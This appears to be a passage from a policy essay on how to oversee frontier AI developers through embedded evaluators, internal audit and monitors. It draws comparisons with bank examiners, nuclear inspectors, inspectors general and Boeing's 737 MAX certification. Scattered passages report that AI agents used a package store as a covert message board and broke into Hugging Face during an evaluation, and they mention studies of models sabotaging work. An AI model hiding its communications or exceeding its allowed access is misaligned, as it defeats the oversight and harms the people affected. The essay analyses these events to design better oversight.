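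The President appoints about half of the inspectors general, with the Senate's consent. The heads of smaller agencies appoint most of the others and can dismiss them, though if a board runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree to a dismissal. An inspector general who audits the people who hired them looks less independent, but some have criticized their agencies severely. The SEC's commissioners appoint its inspector general, and in 2009 H. David Kotz, then in the post, reported that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about the fraudster Bernard Madoff over 16 years and had never investigated him competently. Madoff had already confessed, however, so the commissioners could hardly have resisted an inquiry. Reporting a failure that nobody outside the agency knew about would be a harder test of an inspector general's independence.

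### The dismissals of January 2025

Presidents have always been able to dismiss the inspectors general they appoint, but Congress has tried to make dismissals slower and more visible. Since 2008, a President has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In 2020, President Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning Trump's dealings with Ukraine. In 2022, Congress required the reasons to be detailed and specific to the case.

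On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in short emails citing changing priorities. He gave Congress no notice. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight, partly because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

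The notice rule therefore failed in the case Congress wrote it for. It might have worked better if the law had stated that a dismissal takes effect, and the inspector general loses access to the records, only after the 30 days have passed. This rule would still let the President choose whom to dismiss, so after *Trump v. Slaughter* it should have a better chance in court than a rule limiting his reasons. Those 30 days could give an AI auditor enough time to finish a critical report and send it to Congress.

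### What bank examiners see

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). At the largest banks, their examiners work year-round. They read the same internal risk reports as managers, question the people who wrote them, and test whether the bank's controls work. When they find a weakness, they send the bank a confidential notice, called a "matter requiring attention", with a deadline for fixing the problem. They also rate the bank, and a poor rating can stop it from expanding.

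After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed's examiners had not done more. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, and his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described examiners who deferred to the banks, weakened their conclusions to reach a consensus and were afraid to speak up. One person told him that capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook of those they oversee, had set in within three weeks on the job. The interviews cannot show how common the problem was, but the people describing it worked there and had little to gain from making it up.

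The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and hired more specialists. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014. The New York Fed denied that her findings had anything to do with her dismissal. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman. Whoever was right, her case shows that an embedded expert's findings can still go no further than the expert's own organisation. That would be harder if the expert could report directly to a second reader, as an inspector general can.

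Examiners stationed inside a bank can also be absent from the office where the trouble starts. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office, most of them made in London. The New York Times reported that year that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 OCC staff worked inside the bank, but neither agency had anyone in the office that made the trades. A Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) adds that the bank had told the OCC that the office was exceeding a risk limit and that a new model would cut the measured risk by about half, but nobody at the OCC asked why.

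### How much leniency depends on the examiner

Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, measured how much a bank's rating depends on who examines it. State-chartered banks have two supervisors, one state and one federal (the Federal Reserve or the FDIC). At many of these banks, the two supervisors alternate examinations, usually 12 or 18 months apart. The schedule is set in advance, so a bank cannot ask for the easier team when it is in trouble. The economists could therefore compare the ratings that the two teams gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

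Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge, so the difference affected banks' behavior as well as their ratings. States where the gap was larger had more bank failures, which suggests that the federal examiners were often more accurate, although those states could have differed in other ways.

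The economists found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banks. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, where a harsh rating might reduce lending, and some had fewer resources. An AI auditor who believes in a developer's mission, or worries about slowing its useful work, could be similarly lenient without any financial interest in the company, so rules against owning shares would not prevent it.

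Alternation also gives the public a way to detect leniency. If two evaluation organisations took turns examining the same AI developer on a fixed schedule, and one regularly reported fewer problems, someone could ask why. The handful of leading developers would provide far too few examinations for a statistical study like this one. But a second team reading the same incident log six months later could notice what the first team had let pass.

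### Silicon Valley Bank and warnings without consequences

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many technology start-ups. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve’s Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, is unusually critical of the Fed itself.

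The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. It had been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. In 2022 it changed the assumptions in its risk model so that the risk looked smaller. Examiners still rated its handling of the risk as satisfactory for years and did not issue a formal finding about it until November 2022.

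They had found many other weaknesses. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In August 2022 Fed staff began drafting an agreement to require improvements, but seven months later they had still not delivered it. The review found that supervisors had been slow to grasp how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Between 2016 and 2022, the Fed's supervision staff also shrank slightly while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

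Barr was appointed after the policies he criticised, so he had some reason to blame them. But the missed deadlines and the unfinished agreement are documented. They also weaken the case that legal powers are the main thing embedded AI evaluators lack, since the Fed had strong powers and did not use them in time. A rule that automatically sent unresolved findings to a more senior official, and later to the public, might have helped more than another power.

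Regulators have since loosened bank supervision. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) reports that they had postponed, scaled back or cancelled some examinations and were sending banks fewer formal notices. FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* reports that, under principles the Fed updated in 2026, its staff can take enforcement action over unsafe practices only if they believe the practices create an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's finances. The OCC and FDIC have also adopted a narrower definition of unsafe practices. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked all three agencies to reverse these changes, partly because the probability of a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack is hard to calculate.

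Regulators say they want examiners to concentrate on the financial risks that make banks fail. They can point to Silicon Valley Bank, whose examiners produced dozens of findings but underrated the risk that brought it down. But a high standard of proof works much better for risks with a long history of losses, such as bad loans, than for the risks posed by AI agents. In June 2026, for example, nobody at OpenAI could have shown that agents using a package store as a message board would probably harm another company.

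### Two inspectors at every nuclear plant

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978 and extended the programme to every site after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Each site normally has at least two. They walk through the plant, watch work in the control room, attend meetings and read the problem reports that workers file, sometimes thousands a year. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection and computer security. The NRC publishes most of the inspection results.

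A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the operator to give inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have met the plant's security and safety requirements. The operator must also ensure that workers do not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. The rule against warnings would be useful at an AI company, where staff could otherwise tidy up a discussion channel just before an evaluator joined it. These rules may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review and revise its regulations within 18 months.

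The inspectors' free access did not prevent the programme's most serious failure. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. Acid had been building up on the lid for years. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the resident inspectors knew about the deposits during a shutdown in 2000 but did not consider them a serious safety problem.

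The operator had misled the NRC about how well it had inspected and cleaned the lid. It later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, on top of a record NRC fine of $5.45 million. In late 2001 the NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for an inspection, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's own inspector general reported that a wish to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown had driven much of that decision. The NRC's leaders rejected this, saying that safety had come first. One embedded overseer was checking another, and the public learned of their disagreement because the inspector general did not need the NRC's permission to report it.

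### Rotation and its price

Moving inspectors to another site after a few years makes them less likely to befriend the people they inspect or get used to faults that a newcomer would notice, but it also removes someone who knows the plant. A limit of five or seven years is a compromise. If Beim's interviewee was right that capture can set in within three weeks, that limit is far too long to prevent it by itself. Frequent visits by outside specialists may do more, because they bring a fresh view without removing the inspector who knows the plant.

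A senior bank examiner who has spent most of the past year on one bank also may not take a job there for a year after leaving the agency. The agency pays its examiners, so a bank cannot cut the salary of one who displeases it. But this arrangement protects the agency itself only if the bank cannot switch to another agency. Before 2011 some lenders could choose the Office of Thrift Supervision as their federal supervisor and pay their fees to it. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007. Washington Mutual, which became the largest bank failure in American history, supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

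Rotation conflicts with secrecy more for AI developers than for power plants. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic normally withholds details of its models' architecture from its embedded evaluators, because they may also work for other companies and could leak the information. Rotating the same people between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would add to this fear. Banks share sensitive information with examiners who later examine their competitors, but those examiners work for the government and can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets. Private evaluators are mostly bound by contract. A law that gave them similar duties and penalties would make it easier to rotate them without restricting their access to information.

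### Does the banking comparison fit?

Amodei proposes that each leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents. Clubic reports that Anthropic repeated his comparison with banks in October 2026, when it announced that it had let in six METR employees, but conceded that the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic argues that a large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can, and it wants evaluators to close the same gap at an AI company.

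The comparison is good on access. Much of what an auditor needs to know, such as whether staff ignored an alert or how a release decision was made, is easier to learn by sitting near the people involved than by requesting documents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Bank examiners check banks this way every day.

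The comparison with bank examiners fails on power, because Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, points out that examiners can tell a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and that regulators can close it in extreme cases. Hill thinks that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department when the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Her comments appeared in a CNBC report, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) summarised in Chinese. Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

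Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for several developers, accepts that evaluators have no veto, but he told CNBC that they can still record risks a developer missed and force it to make an informed decision. That has some value, since a manager who has read a written warning cannot later claim ignorance. But written warnings may not be enough to prevent a failure, as Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after its managers had read 31 findings.

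METR more closely resembles an inspector general. Inspectors general cannot order their agencies to do anything, and their influence comes from publishing what they find. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR likewise has the right to publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Bank examiners mostly lack this freedom. Unlike an inspector general, however, METR has no legal right to the records and no legislature that must receive its reports. An evaluator who lost access to Anthropic's systems could complain publicly, but could sue to get it back only if the contract allowed it.

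Amodei (2026) has since asked for legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists embedded evaluators, alongside testing and auditing, among five principles for a law on advanced AI. A statute could give evaluators a right of access that the company cannot end and make it an offence to lie to them, as it already is to lie to a federal bank examiner. If lawmakers also want someone to have the power to stop a dangerous activity, they could give it to a regulator and require evaluators to send it serious findings within a few days, much as inspectors general can force a report to Congress within seven days.

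Two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School would go further and copy bank supervision. Their proposal, as quoted in *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, is for a government supervisor funded by industry fees. The President could dismiss its leaders, but its expert staff would be protected from daily political pressure. The blogger replies that examiners also failed to prevent the collapses of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, and that government agencies are bad at keeping secrets from China. The first objection is fair, though it leaves out the failures that supervision may have prevented, which nobody can count. The second applies to any outsider with deep access, including a private evaluator.

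Hill does not regard bank supervision as a model of success. She notes that supervisors have missed major failures, that critics often accuse them afterwards of being too close to the banks, and that constant supervision is expensive. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so the cost may protect them from new competitors. Restricting embedded evaluators to the few most advanced developers would reduce that problem, because those companies already spend billions on computing.

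### How many evaluators is enough?

Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. His company sells security services, but the difference in staffing is worth examining.

In 2012, JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees and about 110 on-site examiners, or one for every 2,400 employees. A nuclear plant with 700 workers and two resident inspectors has one inspector for every 350 workers. METR's team of six evaluators would be enough for a company of about 14,000 people at JPMorgan's ratio, or about 2,100 at the nuclear plant's. By headcount, the team looks reasonable for a company of a few thousand.

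But headcount is a poor guide to how much work an AI developer has. The July attack alone left far more text than the three outside investigators could read themselves, and a developer may run many hacking evaluations at once without hiring anyone. It would make more sense to base the number of evaluators on how many serious alerts and major release decisions the developer has in a normal week, and to require enough people to review each one before the activity it concerns goes ahead.

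The six also have less support than resident bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, who can call on specialists from their agencies. Clubic reports that METR's team works separately from the METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and that those researchers cannot see its work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets and the team's independence, but the team cannot easily ask for help when several incidents happen in the same week.

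## An audit unit appointed by the company: Boeing and the AI developers

An audit team employed by the developer could get help more easily, because its members could ask any colleague without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders would trust it less, since the company could cut the team's budget or dismiss its head. The aircraft maker Boeing is a useful test of how much this power matters. The US government lets Boeing employees certify much of the company's work on the government's behalf, and after two crashes Congress investigated what some of those employees had known and not reported.

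### What an inside team can do that outsiders cannot

Internal auditors are employees bound by the company's own security rules, so they can examine logs, training methods, the architecture details that Anthropic keeps from METR's evaluators, and even model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without any of this material leaving the company. Keeping the weights inside the company protects safety as well as trade secrets, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

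An internal team also knows the systems. At OpenAI, an internal auditor could have quickly found out what the package store was for and who looked after it. If the alert of 27 June had automatically gone to the auditor as well, the auditor could have searched the store's logs that day and taken the results to a director. An outsider could have been as fast only if they had already been working inside the company with the same access.

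The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. It values outsiders for their independent methods and specialist knowledge, but notes that reviewers who work from documents see how safeguards are meant to operate and can miss how they perform under stress. The Forum represents the companies that auditors would examine, and its approach lets those companies decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Its main claim is still hard to dispute, because an outside auditor can report that nobody followed up an alert, but someone inside the company has to follow it up.

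### Internal audit and the Three Lines Model

Most listed companies have a team called internal audit. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses the term for a specific function that evaluates a company's risk management, is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. An ordinary safety team that checks its colleagues' work would not qualify. He explains internal audit's place through the Three Lines Model, which is especially popular in finance:

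- The first line makes and delivers the product and is responsible for managing its risks.
- The second line gives the first expert help, and also monitors and challenges it. Security and compliance teams usually belong here.
- The third line is internal audit. It stays out of daily operations and tells the board whether the other two lines are working.

External auditors and regulators are outside the company and therefore more independent than any of the three.

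At OpenAI in June, the researchers running the hacking evaluation were the first line, and the security staff who responded to the alert were roughly the second. In its account, OpenAI mentions no third line that could have reviewed the advice to let the run continue.

Internal audit reports to the board because most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that assessment. Under the profession's international standards, the board also approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit.

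Schuett found no public evidence that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function. He argues that one would help in three ways. It could find practices that do not work, for example by challenging test results when the people who tested a model had also built it and wanted to release it. It could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. Staff could also take concerns to it in confidence, without sending dangerous information outside the company.

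Schuett also discusses three weaknesses of internal audit. It slows people down, and an audit that found flaws in a risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent of them. And very few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He thinks the benefits outweigh these weaknesses, but he also wants external auditors and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary.

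His evidence comes from other industries, where studies have associated internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to have both good auditors and little fraud, so these studies are weaker evidence than Olken's experiment with Indonesian roads. None of them tested internal audit at an AI developer.

### Four choices in setting up the unit

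In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address the practical questions that Schuett left open.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model's behaviour; the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls; decisions and oversight | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but cost most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and last longer but can miss technical failures |
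| Who does the work | Employees; employees with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees keep secrets inside but may not convince outsiders. An outside firm looks more independent but knows the company less well and needs sensitive data sent to it |
| How often | Yearly; two to four times a year; after an incident; continuously, with automated checks | Frequent audits keep findings current but take up safety staff's time. Automation reduces that burden but is expensive to build |
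| What auditors can see | Policies and organisation charts; procedures; interviews and incident records; logs, test results and model weights | Deeper access supports stronger conclusions but does more damage if the material leaks |

The July attack makes some of these choices easier. An auditor of AI agents has to check the monitoring itself, because an audit limited to governance might have found that OpenAI had a sensible procedure for responding to alerts. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies but did not patch known software flaws, which attackers exploited in 2017.

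Timing is a harder problem. Major AI models came out about every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote, so an auditor who visited once a year would have found about three new models. They suggest rapid reviews after incidents, but these take six to eight weeks, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only two weeks after the alert of 27 June. An internal auditor could have helped in time only by reading serious alerts as they arrived or by running automated checks. Automated checks need auditing too, as METR found when it had to rely on AI agents to read other agents' transcripts.

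Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. The head could keep the most sensitive material inside the company, and the outsiders would make the result more credible. Gomez and colleagues also warn against letting safety staff audit controls they helped design until a cooling-off period has passed. This rule would be hard to follow at a small developer, where the people who understand a control best have often just built it.

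Another weakness of mixed teams is that an outsider who relies on the insiders' answers adds expert judgement but can still miss whatever the insiders missed or left out. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review the company's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR based its assurance mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence.

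The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice pushes developers towards an arrangement of this kind. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Commitment 8 requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing whether its management of large-scale risks is adequate, and to have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues explain that the commitment lets the company decide how to staff and organise that work. A full internal audit function would satisfy it, but a much weaker arrangement might too.

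### Board oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI has a board committee with considerable power over safety. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and did not object, subject to conditions. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Safety and Security Committee these powers and protections:

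- It belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, or halt the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
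- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that, within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board.

All this is board oversight, in which directors set limits and approve or refuse what managers propose. An auditor would test the records behind those proposals and tell the directors whether they are accurate. The California memorandum does not require anyone to do this for the committee. It does require an Audit & Risk Committee, but that committee belongs to the company, not the nonprofit.

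Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, reports that Kolter has testified that the Safety and Security Committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that the committee uses its powers. But the campaign found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has any dedicated staff. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the alert of 27 June. If the committee depends on managers to tell it about problems, it is in much the same position as Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner before MI5 came forward.

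The committee gained expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI, joined it, but one expert director cannot read a developer's logs every week. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, so even a member of the committee does not ask the public to take its word.

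OpenAI's second line is less protected than its board committee. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, managers can normally reorganise a second-line team without asking the board, which they should not be able to do with internal audit.

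Some of the campaign's criticisms are routine findings that an internal auditor would make. In its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous models, OpenAI promises to review the policy at least once a year. By September 2026 the company had not updated the framework for 17 months, and the text still did not mention the new corporate structure. OpenAI had also published a second policy to comply with Californian and EU rules. That policy mostly covers models released to the public, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models in internal use. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype, so an auditor who checked compliance only with the second policy might have had little to report about it.

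### Anthropic's reviewers and the White House accord

Anthropic also spreads the work among several groups. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required the board to approve changes to the policy and created a Responsible Scaling Officer to see that the company followed it. The first two officers were co-founders. They had the standing to make colleagues listen, but a co-founder with other senior duties is part of management and belongs in the second line.

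Anthropic also has a team whose job is to show how the company's methods for controlling models could fail. It reviewed the 2025 sabotage assessment separately from METR. The team's work is closer to auditing because it involves looking for faults in other people's work. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could do similar tests, but he does not describe the team as an internal audit function. To become one, it would need a direct line to the board and a mandate to examine release decisions and incident handling as well as models.

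The White House accord of September 2026 calls for every signatory to have an internal checking team. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it and that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks whether they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the internal team and the external party.

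This is close to the Three Lines Model, except that the internal team must also ensure that someone fixes the problems it finds. The team may then have to judge its own repairs, and it has a reason to report that they worked. The external auditor could check the repairs instead, but the accord sets no common method for doing so. It would be safer to let managers make the repairs and have the internal team test them.

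### How Boeing employees came to work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design. It has never employed enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises people in the industry to do some of the work. For many years it appointed individual Boeing engineers, who reported to FAA engineers on the parts they checked. In 2009 it instead gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company choose and manage these engineers while the FAA supervised the system as a whole.

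About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority when the company was developing the 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw them had a little over 40 staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and that by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine in ten.

From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, and Boeing staff had certified much of what those airlines flew. Air safety also depends on pilot training, air traffic control and many other things, so this record does not prove that delegating certification to Boeing was safe, but it makes it hard to argue that employees can never check their employer's work.

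The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

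### Silence among the people Boeing employed

In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a report by its Democratic majority that blames both Boeing and the FAA. Some of its most serious findings concern the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. Some of the employees with FAA authority knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An employee with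 FAA authority agreed to the plan. In 2015 another employee with that authority rightly asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS by mistake, but no one raised the question outside Boeing.

Boeing had surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. According to the committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not show how severe the pressure was or whether it changed any decision. But the employees responded before either crash, so hindsight cannot have influenced their answers.

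No comparable survey of an AI developer's safety staff seems to be public. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's Safety and Security Committee, is much weaker evidence. They wrote it a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff, and claimed that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the July investigation. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. The committee could find out more by commissioning an anonymous survey like Boeing's every year and publishing the results.

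The fact that Boeing paid the engineers does not fully explain the silence. The engineers the FAA appointed individually before 2009 were also Boeing employees, but they dealt directly with FAA engineers, who could answer questions or back them up. Under the new system, Boeing's managers stood between the two groups. Nobody measured whether the older system produced more warnings, so the comparison is suggestive at most. But it is consistent with the argument for internal audit, which is that a separate reporting line can protect the auditor's judgement even though the company pays the auditor.

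### Failures that were the FAA's own

Other failures would probably have happened no matter who employed the Boeing engineers, because the FAA's own managers made the decisions. According to the House committee, those managers overruled FAA specialists in Boeing's favour on at least two safety questions, including whether debris from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

The FAA also failed to share information internally. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, and the inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew of the change while key certification engineers did not. Boeing had also not given those engineers the details in its certification documents, so both organisations were at fault.

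The regulator's clearest failure came after the Lion Air crash. In late 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed three months later. A more independent unit at Boeing could have added little to the estimate the FAA already had from its own staff.

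Boeing's control of the employees therefore helps to explain why warnings did not leave the company. The FAA's weakness explains why nobody noticed the warnings were missing and why the agency was slow to act on the danger it knew about. If an AI developer fixed only the first problem, a well-protected internal auditor would report to someone who does nothing. The Federal Reserve's examiners were in a similar position when their findings about Silicon Valley Bank piled up.

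### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tried to make the employees more independent. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, made several changes:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it.
- FAA advisers work with these employees, who can talk to the agency directly.
- A manufacturer's managers face civil penalties if they interfere with the employees' work.
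- The FAA must review the safety assumptions behind new critical features before it delegates their approval.

The FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 such Boeing employees in 2021, before all the changes had taken effect. About a third described pressure or a lack of independence, but the sample was too small to show whether things had improved since 2016. An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. But Boeing could still retaliate when setting salaries and deciding whom to lay off first.

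That finding matters for any internal audit unit, because a rule against dismissing an auditor does little good if a manager can withhold a pay rise. At an AI developer, where much of an employee's pay may be company shares, auditors could also lose a lot of money by delaying a release. The board should set their pay, and none of it should depend on the share price or release dates.

The FAA could also take back the authority it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors issued the certificates in the other weeks, so the agency could compare Boeing's work with its own. A government that relied on an AI developer's internal auditors could make the same kind of comparison by repeating some of their checks, but only if it had enough skilled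 staff.

### A board that did not ask about safety

Boeing also had ordinary internal auditors, which the New York Stock Exchange requires of listed companies, and its board had an audit committee. Neither prevented the MAX's problems, and in 2021 a Delaware court considered why in a shareholder lawsuit against the directors. Drawing on Boeing's internal documents, the shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes and that the audit committee's work on risk concentrated on finance. The court had to accept these allegations at that stage, and it let the main claim proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting fault, and insurers paid. Boeing's board had created a safety committee in August 2019, after both crashes.

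So a company can have an internal audit team that reports to the board and still leave its most dangerous product unaudited. OpenAI could make the same mistake. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, while its Audit & Risk Committee belongs to the company. If OpenAI sold shares to the public and set up an ordinary internal audit team, the team would normally report to the Audit & Risk Committee and spend much of its time on financial controls. The Safety and Security Committee would still depend on managers for information.

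OpenAI could avoid this by giving its Safety and Security Committee a small audit team with the right to read every serious alert and to question anyone. The committee would hire the team's head, set its budget and approve any dismissal. Anthropic's board could do the same. The public would still have to trust the company that the team was doing its job, unless the team also had a legal right to report serious findings to a regulator, much as Boeing's employees can now report theirs to the FAA.

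## Outsiders imposed after alleged wrongdoing: Facebook's assessor, Boeing's monitor and California's suit against OpenAI

A company can decline to set up a strong internal audit team, but once a government accuses it of breaking the law, it may have to accept an outside checker to end the case. The outsider checks whether the company keeps its promises. Lawyers usually call the outsider a monitor when a court order or a settlement with prosecutors creates the role. In its privacy cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses an assessor, normally an accounting or consulting firm that examines the company every two years.

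### Who hires a monitor and who can dismiss one

Prosecutors create most monitorships of large American companies. In a typical settlement, the company nominates about three candidates, and the Justice Department interviews them and picks one. The company pays the monitor and the monitor's staff, which can cost tens of millions of dollars over several years. It must give the monitor access to its documents, offices and employees, though it can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. The monitor reports to the company and the department and recommends changes. The company must adopt them or propose equally effective alternatives.

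A company that dismissed its monitor over an unwelcome finding would breach its settlement, and Department policy requires companies to wait some years before hiring their monitors for other work. These rules block the most obvious rewards for leniency, but many monitors are partners in law firms that hope for further appointments. The next company might not nominate a monitor known for harshness.

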